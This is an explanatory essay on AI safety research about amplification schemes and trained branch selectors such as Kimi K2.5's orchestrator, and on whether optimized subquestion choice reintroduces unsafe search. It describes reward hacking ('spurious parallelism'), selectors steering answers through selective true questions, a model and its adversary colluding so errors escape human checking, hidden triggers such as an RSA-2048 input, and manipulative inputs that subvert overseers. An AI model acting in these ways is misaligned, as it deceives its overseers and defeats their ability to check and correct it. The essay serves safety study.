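# Whether optimizing the choice of subquestions brings unsafe search back into amplification schemes

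## Amplification trees and who chooses the next question

Amplification is a method in AI safety research for answering a hard question by combining many calls to a weaker answerer. A person, or a model trained to imitate one, splits the question into easier ones, has helpers answer them, and uses those answers to answer the original. The helpers can split their own questions too, which produces a tree of questions. Researchers proposed the method for jobs that no human can do or even judge well, such as designing a city's transit system. They hoped it would produce very capable AI without anyone training a system to maximize a score. But the full tree is usually far too large to explore, so someone or something has to choose which questions to ask. A very good chooser would itself be a powerful optimizer, which the method was meant to avoid.

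### One question, down the tree and back

The idealized version of amplification is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Each copy is a node, meaning a worker who receives one question and may ask subquestions.

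Suppose a town asks Hugh, a competent engineer, whether a bridge design is safe. He cannot check everything himself, so he writes three subquestions and hands each to a copy, and the copies do likewise:

- Is this bridge design safe?
  - What loads must it carry?
    - How heavy is the worst traffic jam?
    - How hard does the wind push at this site?
  - Can the materials carry those loads?
    - How strong is the steel in the drawings?
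    - How much of that strength will rust remove in fifty years?
  - How have similar bridges failed?
    - Which bridges of this type have fallen, and why?
    - Does this design share the fault?

One person with a reference book can answer each of the six questions at the bottom. Those answers are combined on the way back up, and Hugh, at the top, receives three short ones. In this example, with invented figures, traffic and wind together come to 1,000 tonnes, and the steel will still hold 1,500 tonnes after fifty years of rust. The third answer is that two bridges of this type fell when a weld cracked, and the new design has the same weld. Hugh replies that the bridge is strong enough but unsafe until someone redesigns the weld. If he had asked only about loads and materials, he would have passed the design, even though every answer he received was correct.

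The recursion makes progress only if the questions get smaller. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that if Hugh forwards his question unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies that do no work, but if he answers what he can and splits up the rest, the process will finish. Christiano acknowledged that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition doesn't determine a single answer. Another reader asked what a finite tree could do with 10 levels, 10 queries per person and a day of thought each. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or three million person-years. Christiano estimated that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass one another pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic.

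### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, approximates the tree with a learned model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the loop for a human H and a model X. In the amplification step, H receives a question and writes a subquestion, X answers it, and H reads the answer before writing the next. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H writes a final answer. H together with several copies of X can do modestly better than X alone. In the distillation step, X learns by supervised learning to produce H's final answer directly from the question. The loop then repeats with the improved X. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* summarizes the loop in pseudocode as A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where A is the model.

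For the bridge, X might first learn to judge how strong a given steel is. In the next round, the engineer uses copies of X to work out whether the materials can carry the loads, and X learns to answer that directly. A round later, it learns to judge the whole design. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the same process as a series of task classes T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. The model solves a task in Tₙ by splitting it into tasks from Tₙ₋₁ that it can already do directly, then trains on its own solutions until it can do Tₙ directly too. Each round builds only one level of the tree, which avoids expanding the full tree, where the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Evans and colleagues warn, though, that a single call cannot in general reproduce what an exponential tree computes.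 AlphaZero, a game-playing program that uses a similar loop, became formidable at chess and Go even though its network never learned perfect play.

This design already includes a learned model that chooses subquestions. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and H′ then generated most of the training data. In their experiments, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human H. They consulted it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. X learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. They say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) likewise lists the assumption that a person,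 given a piece of a task, can identify its smaller components.

### Why people expected it to be safer

The usual alternative is to reward a system according to outcomes, so that it learns whatever behavior brings reward. Nobody can write down a reward that captures everything they care about, so the system maximizes a stand-in, and *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* warns that the optimum of even an almost correct stand-in could be disastrous. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximizes user-reported satisfaction instead of long-term benefit to society, which might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Similarly, a bridge designer rewarded whenever inspectors approve a drawing would get better at producing drawings that pass, including some in which a bad weld is hard to see.

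Amplification with imitation learning has no external score of this kind. How H splits questions and combines the answers implicitly defines what counts as a good answer. Each node does a small job as a person would, so the copy with the steel question looks up the steel. Cotra's summary includes the hopeful inference that the combined system should stay aligned with the human because each copy still makes each decision as a human assistant would.

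The same summary adds the conditions that distillation must not introduce goals of its own, that some human experts must be able to get arbitrarily far by delegating, and that there must be a way to amplify that "reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimization". The choice of subquestions bears on the last condition. The argument for safety covers what a node does with a question it receives, and assumes that the questions are ones a sensible person would ask. If something other than such a person picks the questions for their effect, the argument needs another premise.

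### More branches than anyone can visit

If Hugh is thorough and lists 16 plausible subquestions at every node, a tree seven levels deep has 16⁷, or 268,435,456, paths from the top question to the bottom. At one cent a call, asking every question once would cost about $2.9 million. A budget of 10,000 paths would cover fewer than one in 26,000. Hugh could shorten each list to three questions, but he would then have to choose among 560 possible sets of three at every node.

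Budgets in practice can be much tighter. *DAR* (2026), a study of how models reason about what rules require, tested a recursive set-up limited to 10 rounds and 50 worker calls. In Hugh's tree, 50 calls would cover the 16 questions on the first level and 34 of the 256 on the second. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.863 when asked directly and 0.125 when it worked recursively, though the two methods scored about the same on a task with only two possible answers. The comparison shows that splitting a problem can lose a great deal of accuracy, but it does not isolate the budget as the cause, so it is weak evidence about the effect of selecting subquestions.

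IDA trains one level at a time, so it never walks the full tree, but questions still have to be selected. H can ask only k subquestions about each question. The pool of training questions also has to cover every subquestion that will come up later, and Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to build that pool.

### Proposing, expanding, stopping

Choosing the next question involves three decisions: which subquestions to propose, which of those to split further or work on more closely, and when to stop and answer. The branch selector is the person, rule or learned policy that makes these decisions, and several selectors can share them.

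Proposing subquestions matters most in one respect, because no later step can recover a question that nobody raised. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split test items into subtasks (8.86 per item on average), answer them all, and flag those where its confidence was below 0.8, about 20%, for a person to answer. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, but it did not improve on three sets of deception-detection items. For those items, the model had split up the surface content of the conversations (gardening advice, in one case) and had never listed as a subtask whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The test portion had only 122 items across eight datasets, so the individual percentages are rough, but the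 missing subtask is a plausible explanation for the lack of improvement, and it is the same kind of omission as Hugh forgetting to ask about past failures.

The quality of the proposals can also determine whether recursion helps at all. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which the model receives its input as a variable in a programming environment and writes code that splits the input and calls a model on the pieces. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 50.6% this way, and 65.6% when the prompt included hints on splitting the problems. On the mathematics portion, it solved 26.0% without recursion, 5.6% with recursion but no hints, and 32.0% with recursion and hints.

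Proposing a subquestion also includes wording it, which matters because a node has little information beyond the question itself. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines systems in which one model writes queries for another to research. The first model sometimes packed several subtasks into one query, which made the second model's job harder. Information about failed searches could also be lost unless the second model explicitly reported it to the first. If the copy investigating past collapses cannot open the records and does not say so, Hugh may conclude that there were no collapses.

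One decision is when to stop asking subquestions. *Recursive amplification*, a programming tutorial from the research non-profit Ought, uses a fixed depth: at depth 0 the model just answers, at depth 1 it asks one layer of subquestions, and so on. But no single depth suits every task. With GPT-5 on a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured scores of 43.9, 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 as they raised the permitted depth from 0 to 3. On questions about computer code, the score peaked at 66.0 at depth 2, then fell to 58.0. Evans and colleagues suggest adapting the effort to the problem, for instance by letting the quick distilled model answer first and splitting the question only when that model's confidence is low. They also ask which problems to decompose first, which is the expansion decision, and think a system could learn to make all such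 choices.

One model can end up making all three decisions while a person formally keeps the last word. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed up the earlier delegation study with a version in which the model had to explain how each subtask related to the purpose of the check. The model proposed the subtasks, filled in those it was confident about, and then either split the unresolved ones further or drafted a final answer for the person to review. On one dataset of factual questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank for the person in 86.5% of sessions. Across the whole suite, on items the model got wrong on its own, panels of human raters were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with it. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. Still, a person reviewing a list that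 the model both wrote and answered has much less control than one who chooses the questions.

### A person's habits or a new optimizer

If a person chooses the subquestions, the tree reflects that person's habits. An engineer who has never seen a weld crack may not think to ask about welds, and a model trained to imitate her will leave out the same question. Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions, and they consider finding better ones part of the research. Christiano and colleagues expected that once the model being trained was very sophisticated, the human might delegate even the task of identifying a useful subquestion to it. The obvious next step is to train a policy to make the choices that lead to good results, which adds a new optimizer to the scheme.

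The incentive to optimize is strong. Christiano defined both an imitative version of HCH and a variant in which a learning algorithm maximizes a human's evaluation of its output at every node. His intuition was that the maximizing variant could probably match the full capability of the underlying algorithm and that the imitative one probably could not. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded human makes the system weaker but more likely to reflect the human's interests.

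An optimized branch selector might bring back unsafe search, meaning a search strong enough to find and exploit errors in whatever evaluates its results. The selector might learn to ask questions that raise its measured score without improving the final answer. It might find a rare question that makes an otherwise careful node answer badly or stop cooperating. It might also steer the tree toward a preferred answer through questions whose answers are all true. For example, Hugh might hear a lot about steel and nothing about welds. One proposed limit is to reward each choice only for its immediate rating, with no credit for later events in the tree. A person could instead approve every choice before the tree grows. Picking branches at random would remove the optimizer from the choice. A second selector, working against the first, could also open branches that the first avoids.

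## How a branch selector is built and trained

The danger a branch selector adds depends largely on the source of its training signal. A selector can learn to copy the subquestions that people ask, to predict which of a model's answers are wrong, or to ask whatever leads to a high score for the final result. Copying involves very little search, while training on final results involves a great deal, and engineers who tried the latter had to stop the selector from gaming its score.

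### Copying a person's subquestions

Christiano and colleagues trained a branch selector, H′, to imitate the expert H and save H's time. H′ takes a question, along with any subquestions and answers so far, and outputs either the next subquestion or a final answer. It is trained on records of H's work, each of the form (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), which contain the question, each subquestion H wrote with the answer the model X gave, and H's conclusion. H′ learns to predict the parts that H wrote, and its training does not reward or penalize subquestions based on how useful they proved.

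H keeps adding records throughout training, even while H′ stands in for H and X learns from the results. The steps have to overlap because X's answers are random at first and informative later. H will respond differently as the answers change, so H′ needs new records to match H's responses.

The arrangement needs little expert time. Training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while H′ needed at most tens of thousands of H's decompositions. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar saving on realistic tasks, because splitting up a problem with X's help is easier than solving it alone. Computation per question roughly doubled, since each new training pair took 3 to 10 calls to X and H′. A real engineer would also be much harder to copy than the hand-coded algorithm that played H.

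A model that imitates an expert also imitates any searching the expert does. In the shortest-path task, H has to name the first stop on the way from one point to another. H asks X for one candidate and gets a second either from X or by picking a random neighbor of the starting point. If both are neighbors, H asks X how far each one is from the destination and keeps the closer. X then learns to give that answer directly, and in later rounds H compares it with new candidates. Over many rounds this amounts to a search for the best neighbor, even though H′ never compares more than two at once. A neighbor can also win just because X underestimates its distance. But the training of H′ doesn't reward it for comparing 50 candidates or for looking for ones that X misjudges.

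### Sending the human to the weakest answer

Copying gives no guidance on which subquestions most deserve a person's time. Adversarial IDA, a design for training a model with fewer human answers, adds a second model, the adversary, to identify them. The human still writes the subquestions. The adversary scores the first model's answer to each subquestion it is given, predicting how wrong the answer is, with lower scores for worse answers. It is trained on the actual error, which the system can measure whenever the tree works out the same subquestion more carefully.

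In a simplified form, with two subquestions at a time, the procedure goes like this:

1. Draw a question from the training questions or from an adversary that generates them.
2. Give it to the human, who either answers it, which ends the procedure, or splits it into two subquestions.
3. Have the model answer both subquestions and the adversary score both answers.
4. Add random noise to the scores, so that the system sometimes explores the other branch, and pick the subquestion with the lower result. Take that one back to step 2 and work it out in full. Keep the model's answer to the other one.
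5. Show both answers to the human, who either gives a final answer or writes two more subquestions, which go to step 3.

Afterwards, the model trains to match the answers, and the adversary trains to predict the model's errors. The model also learns the human's two jobs, splitting questions and combining answers. In later rounds, the model does those jobs itself wherever the adversary's score exceeds a set threshold, and the human does them otherwise.

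Suppose Hugh asks whether the materials are strong enough and whether similar bridges have failed. The model answers that the materials are strong enough and that no similar bridge has ever failed. If the model has often missed old accident records, the adversary should give the answer about failures a lower score, and a person will check the records.

The adversary could also help someone check a finished tree. Reading all n nodes takes O(n) time. With a perfect adversary, the reader can start at the top and move at each level to the subquestion with the worst score, which takes time proportional to the tree's depth, or O(log n). A tree with 20 levels and two subquestions per node has 1,048,575 nodes, and the reader would visit 20.

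That saving depends heavily on the adversary being perfect. It has to recognize near the top of the tree that a mistake lies many levels down. If it picks the right branch 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 19 choices right is about 38%. It also learns from disagreements between the model's quick answer and the tree's more careful one, so it can't learn about errors that both share. For example, if nobody in the tree asks about welds, following the worst scores won't lead to the weld.

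A reviewer of the design questioned why exactly one subquestion in each pair should go to the human. When both answers are good, this wastes the human's work, and when both are bad, one bad answer gets through. In the reviewer's variant, the system decides separately for each subquestion, working it out in full with probability f(Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the adversary's score, and otherwise keeping the model's answer. The human may therefore see neither subquestion, one or both. When both scores are good, the step becomes ordinary distillation, so the reviewer would drop the separate distillation phase and later rounds. The designer agreed that the later rounds could merge into the main procedure, but pointed out that the adversary is very poor at first, so the threshold for trusting it would have to change gradually. The variant also gives up a safeguard of the original procedure, in which a person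 works on at least one branch of every question that gets split until the model takes over the human's jobs.

The designer gave reasons why adding an adversary could make IDA less safe. One of the two models might become much stronger than the other, so that, for example, the adversary can no longer recognize the model's mistakes. Letting each model consult the other might keep them closer in strength. A model might also behave badly only on an input that no adversary can produce in advance, so testing would never trigger the behavior. The usual example is an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored.

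The remaining danger, which bears most directly on the choice of branches, is that the model and the adversary could cooperate. Suppose training has given both of them goals other than minimizing their measured errors. On some question, the model gives the answer that serves those goals, and the adversary gives that answer an excellent score. The system then works out the other subquestion. Nobody produces a careful answer to compare with the model's, so neither the model's nor the adversary's measured error goes up, and training doesn't correct them. The noise in step 4 will occasionally send the question to the human anyway, but a large enough gap between the scores makes that arbitrarily unlikely.

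The designer had no solution to this problem or to the RSA-2048 one, and did not offer the scheme as a way to build aligned AI. The proposal included no experiments, so the cooperation scenario rests on reasoning about what the training would fail to punish. Still, if that reasoning is right, a selector could do harm without writing any questions, just by keeping one closed.

### Rewarding an orchestrator for the final result

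Christiano and colleagues remarked that with an outside measure of quality, an AI could search for the decompositions that worked best, so no human would need to propose them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has such a measure for tasks with checkable answers. It trained a branch selector for its language model Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to reward. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the selector an orchestrator and its workers subagents. In an example from Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, a user wants the top three creators in each of 100 niche YouTube subjects. The orchestrator first researches and defines the subjects, then creates 100 subagents to search them in parallel.

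The orchestrator receives the user's task and, later, a message from each subagent when it finishes. It calls one tool to create a subagent with a name and standing instructions, and another to send that subagent a task. The orchestrator can also search the web itself, and it ends the run by giving an answer.

An orchestrator has more control than H′ or the adversary has, because it shapes the answerer as well as the question. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as orchestrators, describes systems in which the orchestrator sets each worker's role, underlying model, tools and background information. In HCH, every node is the same careful Hugh, but an orchestrator could give the steel question to a worker told to consider only steel.

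Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model. If they all learned at once, it would be unclear whether a wrong final answer came from a bad question by the orchestrator or a bad answer by a subagent, and a right final answer could hide several mistakes. Freezing the subagents avoids that confusion and makes training more stable. It also keeps their weaknesses in place while the orchestrator learns, apart from one planned change from small subagents to larger ones. The orchestrator therefore has many chances to find out which questions they handle well and which they get wrong.

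The system makes several attempts at each training task, then makes the choices in attempts that scored above average more likely and the choices in those that scored below average less likely. If two of four attempts succeed, every subquestion in the successful attempts gets the same credit, including any that were pointless, so it takes many attempts to sort the useful ones from the rest. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, warns that the signal about any single decision can get harder to estimate as runs grow longer. Runs with K2.5 can involve up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. The training formula also penalizes the orchestrator for moving far from its previous version, which restrains each update but doesn't limit how far the orchestrator can move over thousands of updates.

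### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

The Kimi Team's name for the method is Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. For a task x and a solution y, the reward is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The term r_perf scores the final solution, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the solution.

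The extra terms address two failures. In serial collapse, the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. Feedback on delegation is late and noisy, and an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating will probably score better alone, so it gets little of the practice it needs. Rewarding it for creating subagents encourages it to delegate, but it can also earn that reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The Kimi Team calls this second failure spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking. That makes it a case of Goodharting, which means raising a proxy score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

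The completion reward is meant to stop this, since a subagent with no sensible task is less likely to complete one. But it is also a proxy, and an orchestrator could raise its completion rate by assigning trivial subtasks, which is a good reason to phase the term out. The Kimi Team describes both failures but doesn't report how often they occurred or how well the extra reward terms worked.

Another safeguard is the way the team counts steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The number of "critical steps" is

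CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

where S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number that subagent i takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts. Suppose the orchestrator sends out the bridge questions, and loads take 10 steps, materials 30 and past failures 12. The stage costs 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the whole team took 53. Splitting the materials question into two parts of 15 steps brings the cost down to 16. Adding ten idle subagents that take five steps each would leave it at 31.

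The training and testing budget is measured in critical steps, so the orchestrator gains from dividing long jobs evenly. It gains almost nothing from padding, but this measure doesn't penalize padding either, because only the longest branch counts. Critical steps measure only time, so a quick subquestion counts the same whether it is irrelevant to the task or settles it.

The training tasks also encourage delegation. The team wrote prompts for tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as broad searches, long document analyses and large batches of downloads. The prompts contain no instruction to delegate, but delegating is an advantage on these tasks.

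### What the Kimi scores compare

The Kimi Team tested the swarm on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, and WideSearch, which requires collecting many items from many sources. WideSearch scores are item-level F1, which falls when items are missing or wrong. The team also used an in-house benchmark with tasks designed to favor parallel work.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 alone, discarding its history when full | K2.5 swarm |
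|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| In-house swarm benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The swarm's headline gain on BrowseComp is 17.8 points over a single agent that scored 60.6, but that agent failed automatically whenever it ran out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. When the team let the same agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, which reduced the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. The swarm could also do far more work, because the orchestrator's limit of 15 steps did not include the steps of its subagents, which could take up to 100 each.

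All the baselines are single agents, with no untrained orchestrator using the same subagents, so the scores don't show how much of the benefit comes from training the selector and how much from having a team. Accuracy and parallelism rose together during training, which suggests that the training had some effect. The clearest gain is in speed, which the reward was designed to improve. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

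A later result also suggests that much of the advantage on BrowseComp came from having more room in the context window. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company's newer model scored 90.4 with a window of one million tokens (word pieces), about four times K2.5's, and no management of its history. K3 is also stronger in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Orchestrators since K2.5

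Moonshot has made its swarms larger while keeping the same basic training method. K2.6, the next version, can use up to 300 subagents, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes the same frozen subagents and the same rewards for quality, parallel work and completion. The current product, which runs on K3, has the same limit, and Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* still gives PARL as its training method.

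Kimi K2.5 was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator in Zhang's collection of 84 works and systems up to May 2026, but Moonshot has not published enough to reproduce the training. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, though the companies had not disclosed whether they train the coordination. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. K2.5's orchestrator decides when to submit its answer, but it learns this only through the reward for the whole run.

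The newer *E³-Orch* (2026) also keeps the workers frozen but gives the orchestrator more detailed feedback. During training, it branches at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the results of different choices, which makes it easier to tell which decision mattered. Its reward covers task performance, the cost of running the workers, and completeness (whether the plans are well formed and executable). Penalizing cost could discourage the idle subagents that the critical-steps measure leaves out.

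*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) addresses the delay before an orchestrator receives its final reward. A subagent may take dozens of steps before it returns anything, and a task may need several subagents in turn. The method therefore uses what the subagents send back as supervision for the orchestrator, in addition to the final reward. This gives the orchestrator more guidance from each run, but some of it comes from the workers it directs, so the orchestrator could learn to choose tasks that bring favorable feedback whether or not they help with the answer.

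### How much optimization goes into the choice

Selecting subquestions by imitation involves the least optimization. H′ is trained to match what the expert would ask, so any search in its choices is search the expert already does. Adversarial IDA adds an optimizer, but a narrow one. The adversary chooses between two subquestions that a human wrote, and its training rewards accurate predictions of error, not a particular final answer. The adversary has somewhat more influence in the coin-flipping variant because it can leave both branches closed.

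Kimi's orchestrator goes well beyond either of these. It writes the questions and the workers' instructions, and it decides how many workers to create and when to finish. Training optimizes all of these choices for a higher final score. *E³-Orch* and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* go further because they draw more information about the orchestrator's choices from each run.

A design can also move along this scale as it develops. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximize it. If X also took over the job of finding useful subquestions, a scheme that began with imitation would end up with a selector that optimizes for reward.

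Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 as a product. It resembles amplification in structure, though its tree is only one level deep, because only the orchestrator has the tools to create subagents, and no human's way of reasoning guides the process. It is useful evidence because its engineers optimized a selector for ordinary commercial reasons and had to guard against it gaming a simple proxy. When a task has a known solution, Moonshot's training can check the answer by rule, an advantage that amplification would often lack. For open-ended tasks, it uses other models to grade the result, and a selector for the questions amplification is meant to answer would usually have to learn from such judgments.

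## Measuring how hard a selector searches

Ranking selectors by how much they optimize doesn't show how much selection is too much. Christiano proposed a way to quantify this while working on a security problem. Some questions might make an otherwise careful person stop cooperating, and he wanted to measure how hard such questions are to find. The same measure, in bits, can describe how far a branch selector moves the questions in a tree from those that would arise without selection for a score.

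### Bits as a count of samples

Suppose Hugh picks questions at random, with no bad intentions. Sometimes he types random characters, and sometimes he asks about an event in his life. Half the time he thinks of a random question, imagines working on it, and picks one of the subquestions that come up. The whole procedure defines the base distribution, µ, and µ(Q) is the probability that it produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is

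k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A question of 10 bits comes up about once in 1,000 draws, and a question of 20 bits about once in a million.

A selector can ask many different questions, so Christiano extended the measure to distributions. If η(Q) is the probability that the selector asks Q, its complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions. For example, a selector that makes some question 16 times as likely as Hugh would, and no question more than that, has a complexity of 4 bits. Hugh could reproduce its distribution exactly by drawing questions at random and keeping about one in 16. Matching a selector of k bits takes about 2ᵏ random draws for each question kept, which is how bits measure selection pressure.

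The ratio matters because most long questions are improbable. A detailed question about one particular bridge has a tiny probability under µ, but a selector that chooses it no more often than Hugh would is applying no optimization pressure toward it.

### Splitting a question until the pieces are safe

Christiano calls an input an attack if it makes a person stop behaving cooperatively. For example, a clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the work. Consulting more copies of the person doesn't prevent this. If one of ten copies misbehaves by chance, the other nine can outvote it, but an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all ten.

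Christiano hoped that splitting questions would help where voting does not. His argument uses two levels of complexity: kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰, the level at which questions are too simple to split further.

1. Questions simpler than kᴬ contain no attack, because kᴬ belongs to the simplest one.
2. The group splits every question above k⁰ into simpler pieces. No one reads the original in full. Each person sees a small part and refers to the rest by pointers.
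3. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, the group can keep splitting until every piece that a person reads is safe.
4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made up of such groups is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

The argument works only if some splitting procedure always yields simpler pieces, the simplest questions are safe, and a group of cooperative people acts cooperatively as a whole. The last condition is not guaranteed. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants and then which behavior is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but together they produce an optimizer for a possibly mistaken description of the user's wishes. A critic added that a group capable of answering general questions can probably carry out any computation, so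 a malicious input might get it to run a harmful program even though no member reads anything harmful. Christiano later concluded that his splitting procedure could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### Why each piece has to lose five bits

Half of Hugh's random questions are subquestions of other random questions. This gives a lower limit on the probability of a subquestion Q′:

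µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The sum runs over every question Qᵢ that could lead to Q′, and N is the number of subquestions per question. If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32, a penalty of 5 bits. Q′ is certain to be simpler than its parent only if the parent contributes at most 1/32 of the sum. This means that someone who reads Q′ must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent, so Q′ must omit about 5 bits of information about it.

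Suppose the question about Hugh's bridge has a complexity of 40 bits. The subquestion "How strong is this grade of steel?" might come from any of 1,024 equally likely questions about bridges, cranes and ships. The formula subtracts 10 bits for this and adds a penalty of 5, so the subquestion's complexity is below 35 bits. But if the subquestion also names the river and the town and describes the suspect weld, it may fit only one parent question. The formula then guarantees only that its complexity is below 45 bits, so it could be more complex than the original question. The subquestion might still be simple, since Hugh could also arrive at it in other ways, but the security argument no longer gives a reason to expect that.

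Packing information in like this can improve a selector's results, because a node will often answer better with more background. An orchestrator trained on final results, as Kimi's is, would tend to learn to do this. If the original question contained a manipulative passage, then even without any harmful aim the selector might copy the passage into one subquestion after another until a single worker read all of it.

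Smaller pieces are safer in this respect but less useful. Christiano accepted that a system built this way would lose abilities. For example, it would translate French less well because no one would read a whole sentence. He described the result as an impoverished overseer that can respond only to the billion most common questions, but hoped that enough copies could still reason about anything, consulting a dictionary where necessary. A critic replied that the system might also lose people's sense of what a user means and what counts as helping. If so, splitting the work would remove some of the judgment that was supposed to make the system safe.

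### How many random questions are safe

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions (26.6 bits) not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰ (99.7 bits). He wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Both figures are guesses about a thoughtful AI researcher who has heard about all the known dangers, and no experiment supports them.

Christiano did describe how someone could check the lower figure. A person who considers a new question every 30 seconds, full-time, gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to consider 10⁸. He thought they could go much faster by looking closely only at promising candidates, and that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. But if a random sample of 10⁸ questions contained no attacks, the tester could be 95% confident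 only that attacks make up fewer than about 3 in 10⁸ questions.

Language models are easier to test in bulk than people. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 queries for each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They measured each query's probability of success and found that the highest probability in a batch grows predictably with the size of the batch. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A selector changes that distribution, so a forecast based on random questions would have to be corrected for the selection pressure.

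Whether a question produces a harmful output is also a matter of probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful output appears only after 10,000 or more samples. A tester who asked each of those queries once would almost certainly judge them safe. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that finding a behavior by sampling becomes less practical the rarer the behavior is. Deliberate searching can find such cases sooner, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability, which Christiano's measure requires.

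### The best of sixteen

One of the simplest selectors draws n candidate questions from µ, scores them, and asks the one with the highest score. It can ask a question Q only if Q is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times µ(Q). Its complexity is therefore at most log₂ n. For the best of 16, that is 4 bits, which means the selector can't make any question more than 16 times as likely as under µ. This limit holds for any score, even one designed by an enemy.

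Only the very highest-scoring questions get the full factor of 16. According to a formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), selection multiplies a question's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of base questions that score lower. With 16 candidates, a question at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

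Researchers usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the largest ratio. It is the mean of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over the questions the selector asks. For the best of n, the standard formula is log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms and the result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 16 it gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If there are only two possible outcomes, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however large n gets. The formula is accurate when every outcome is so rare that the n draws hardly ever repeat.

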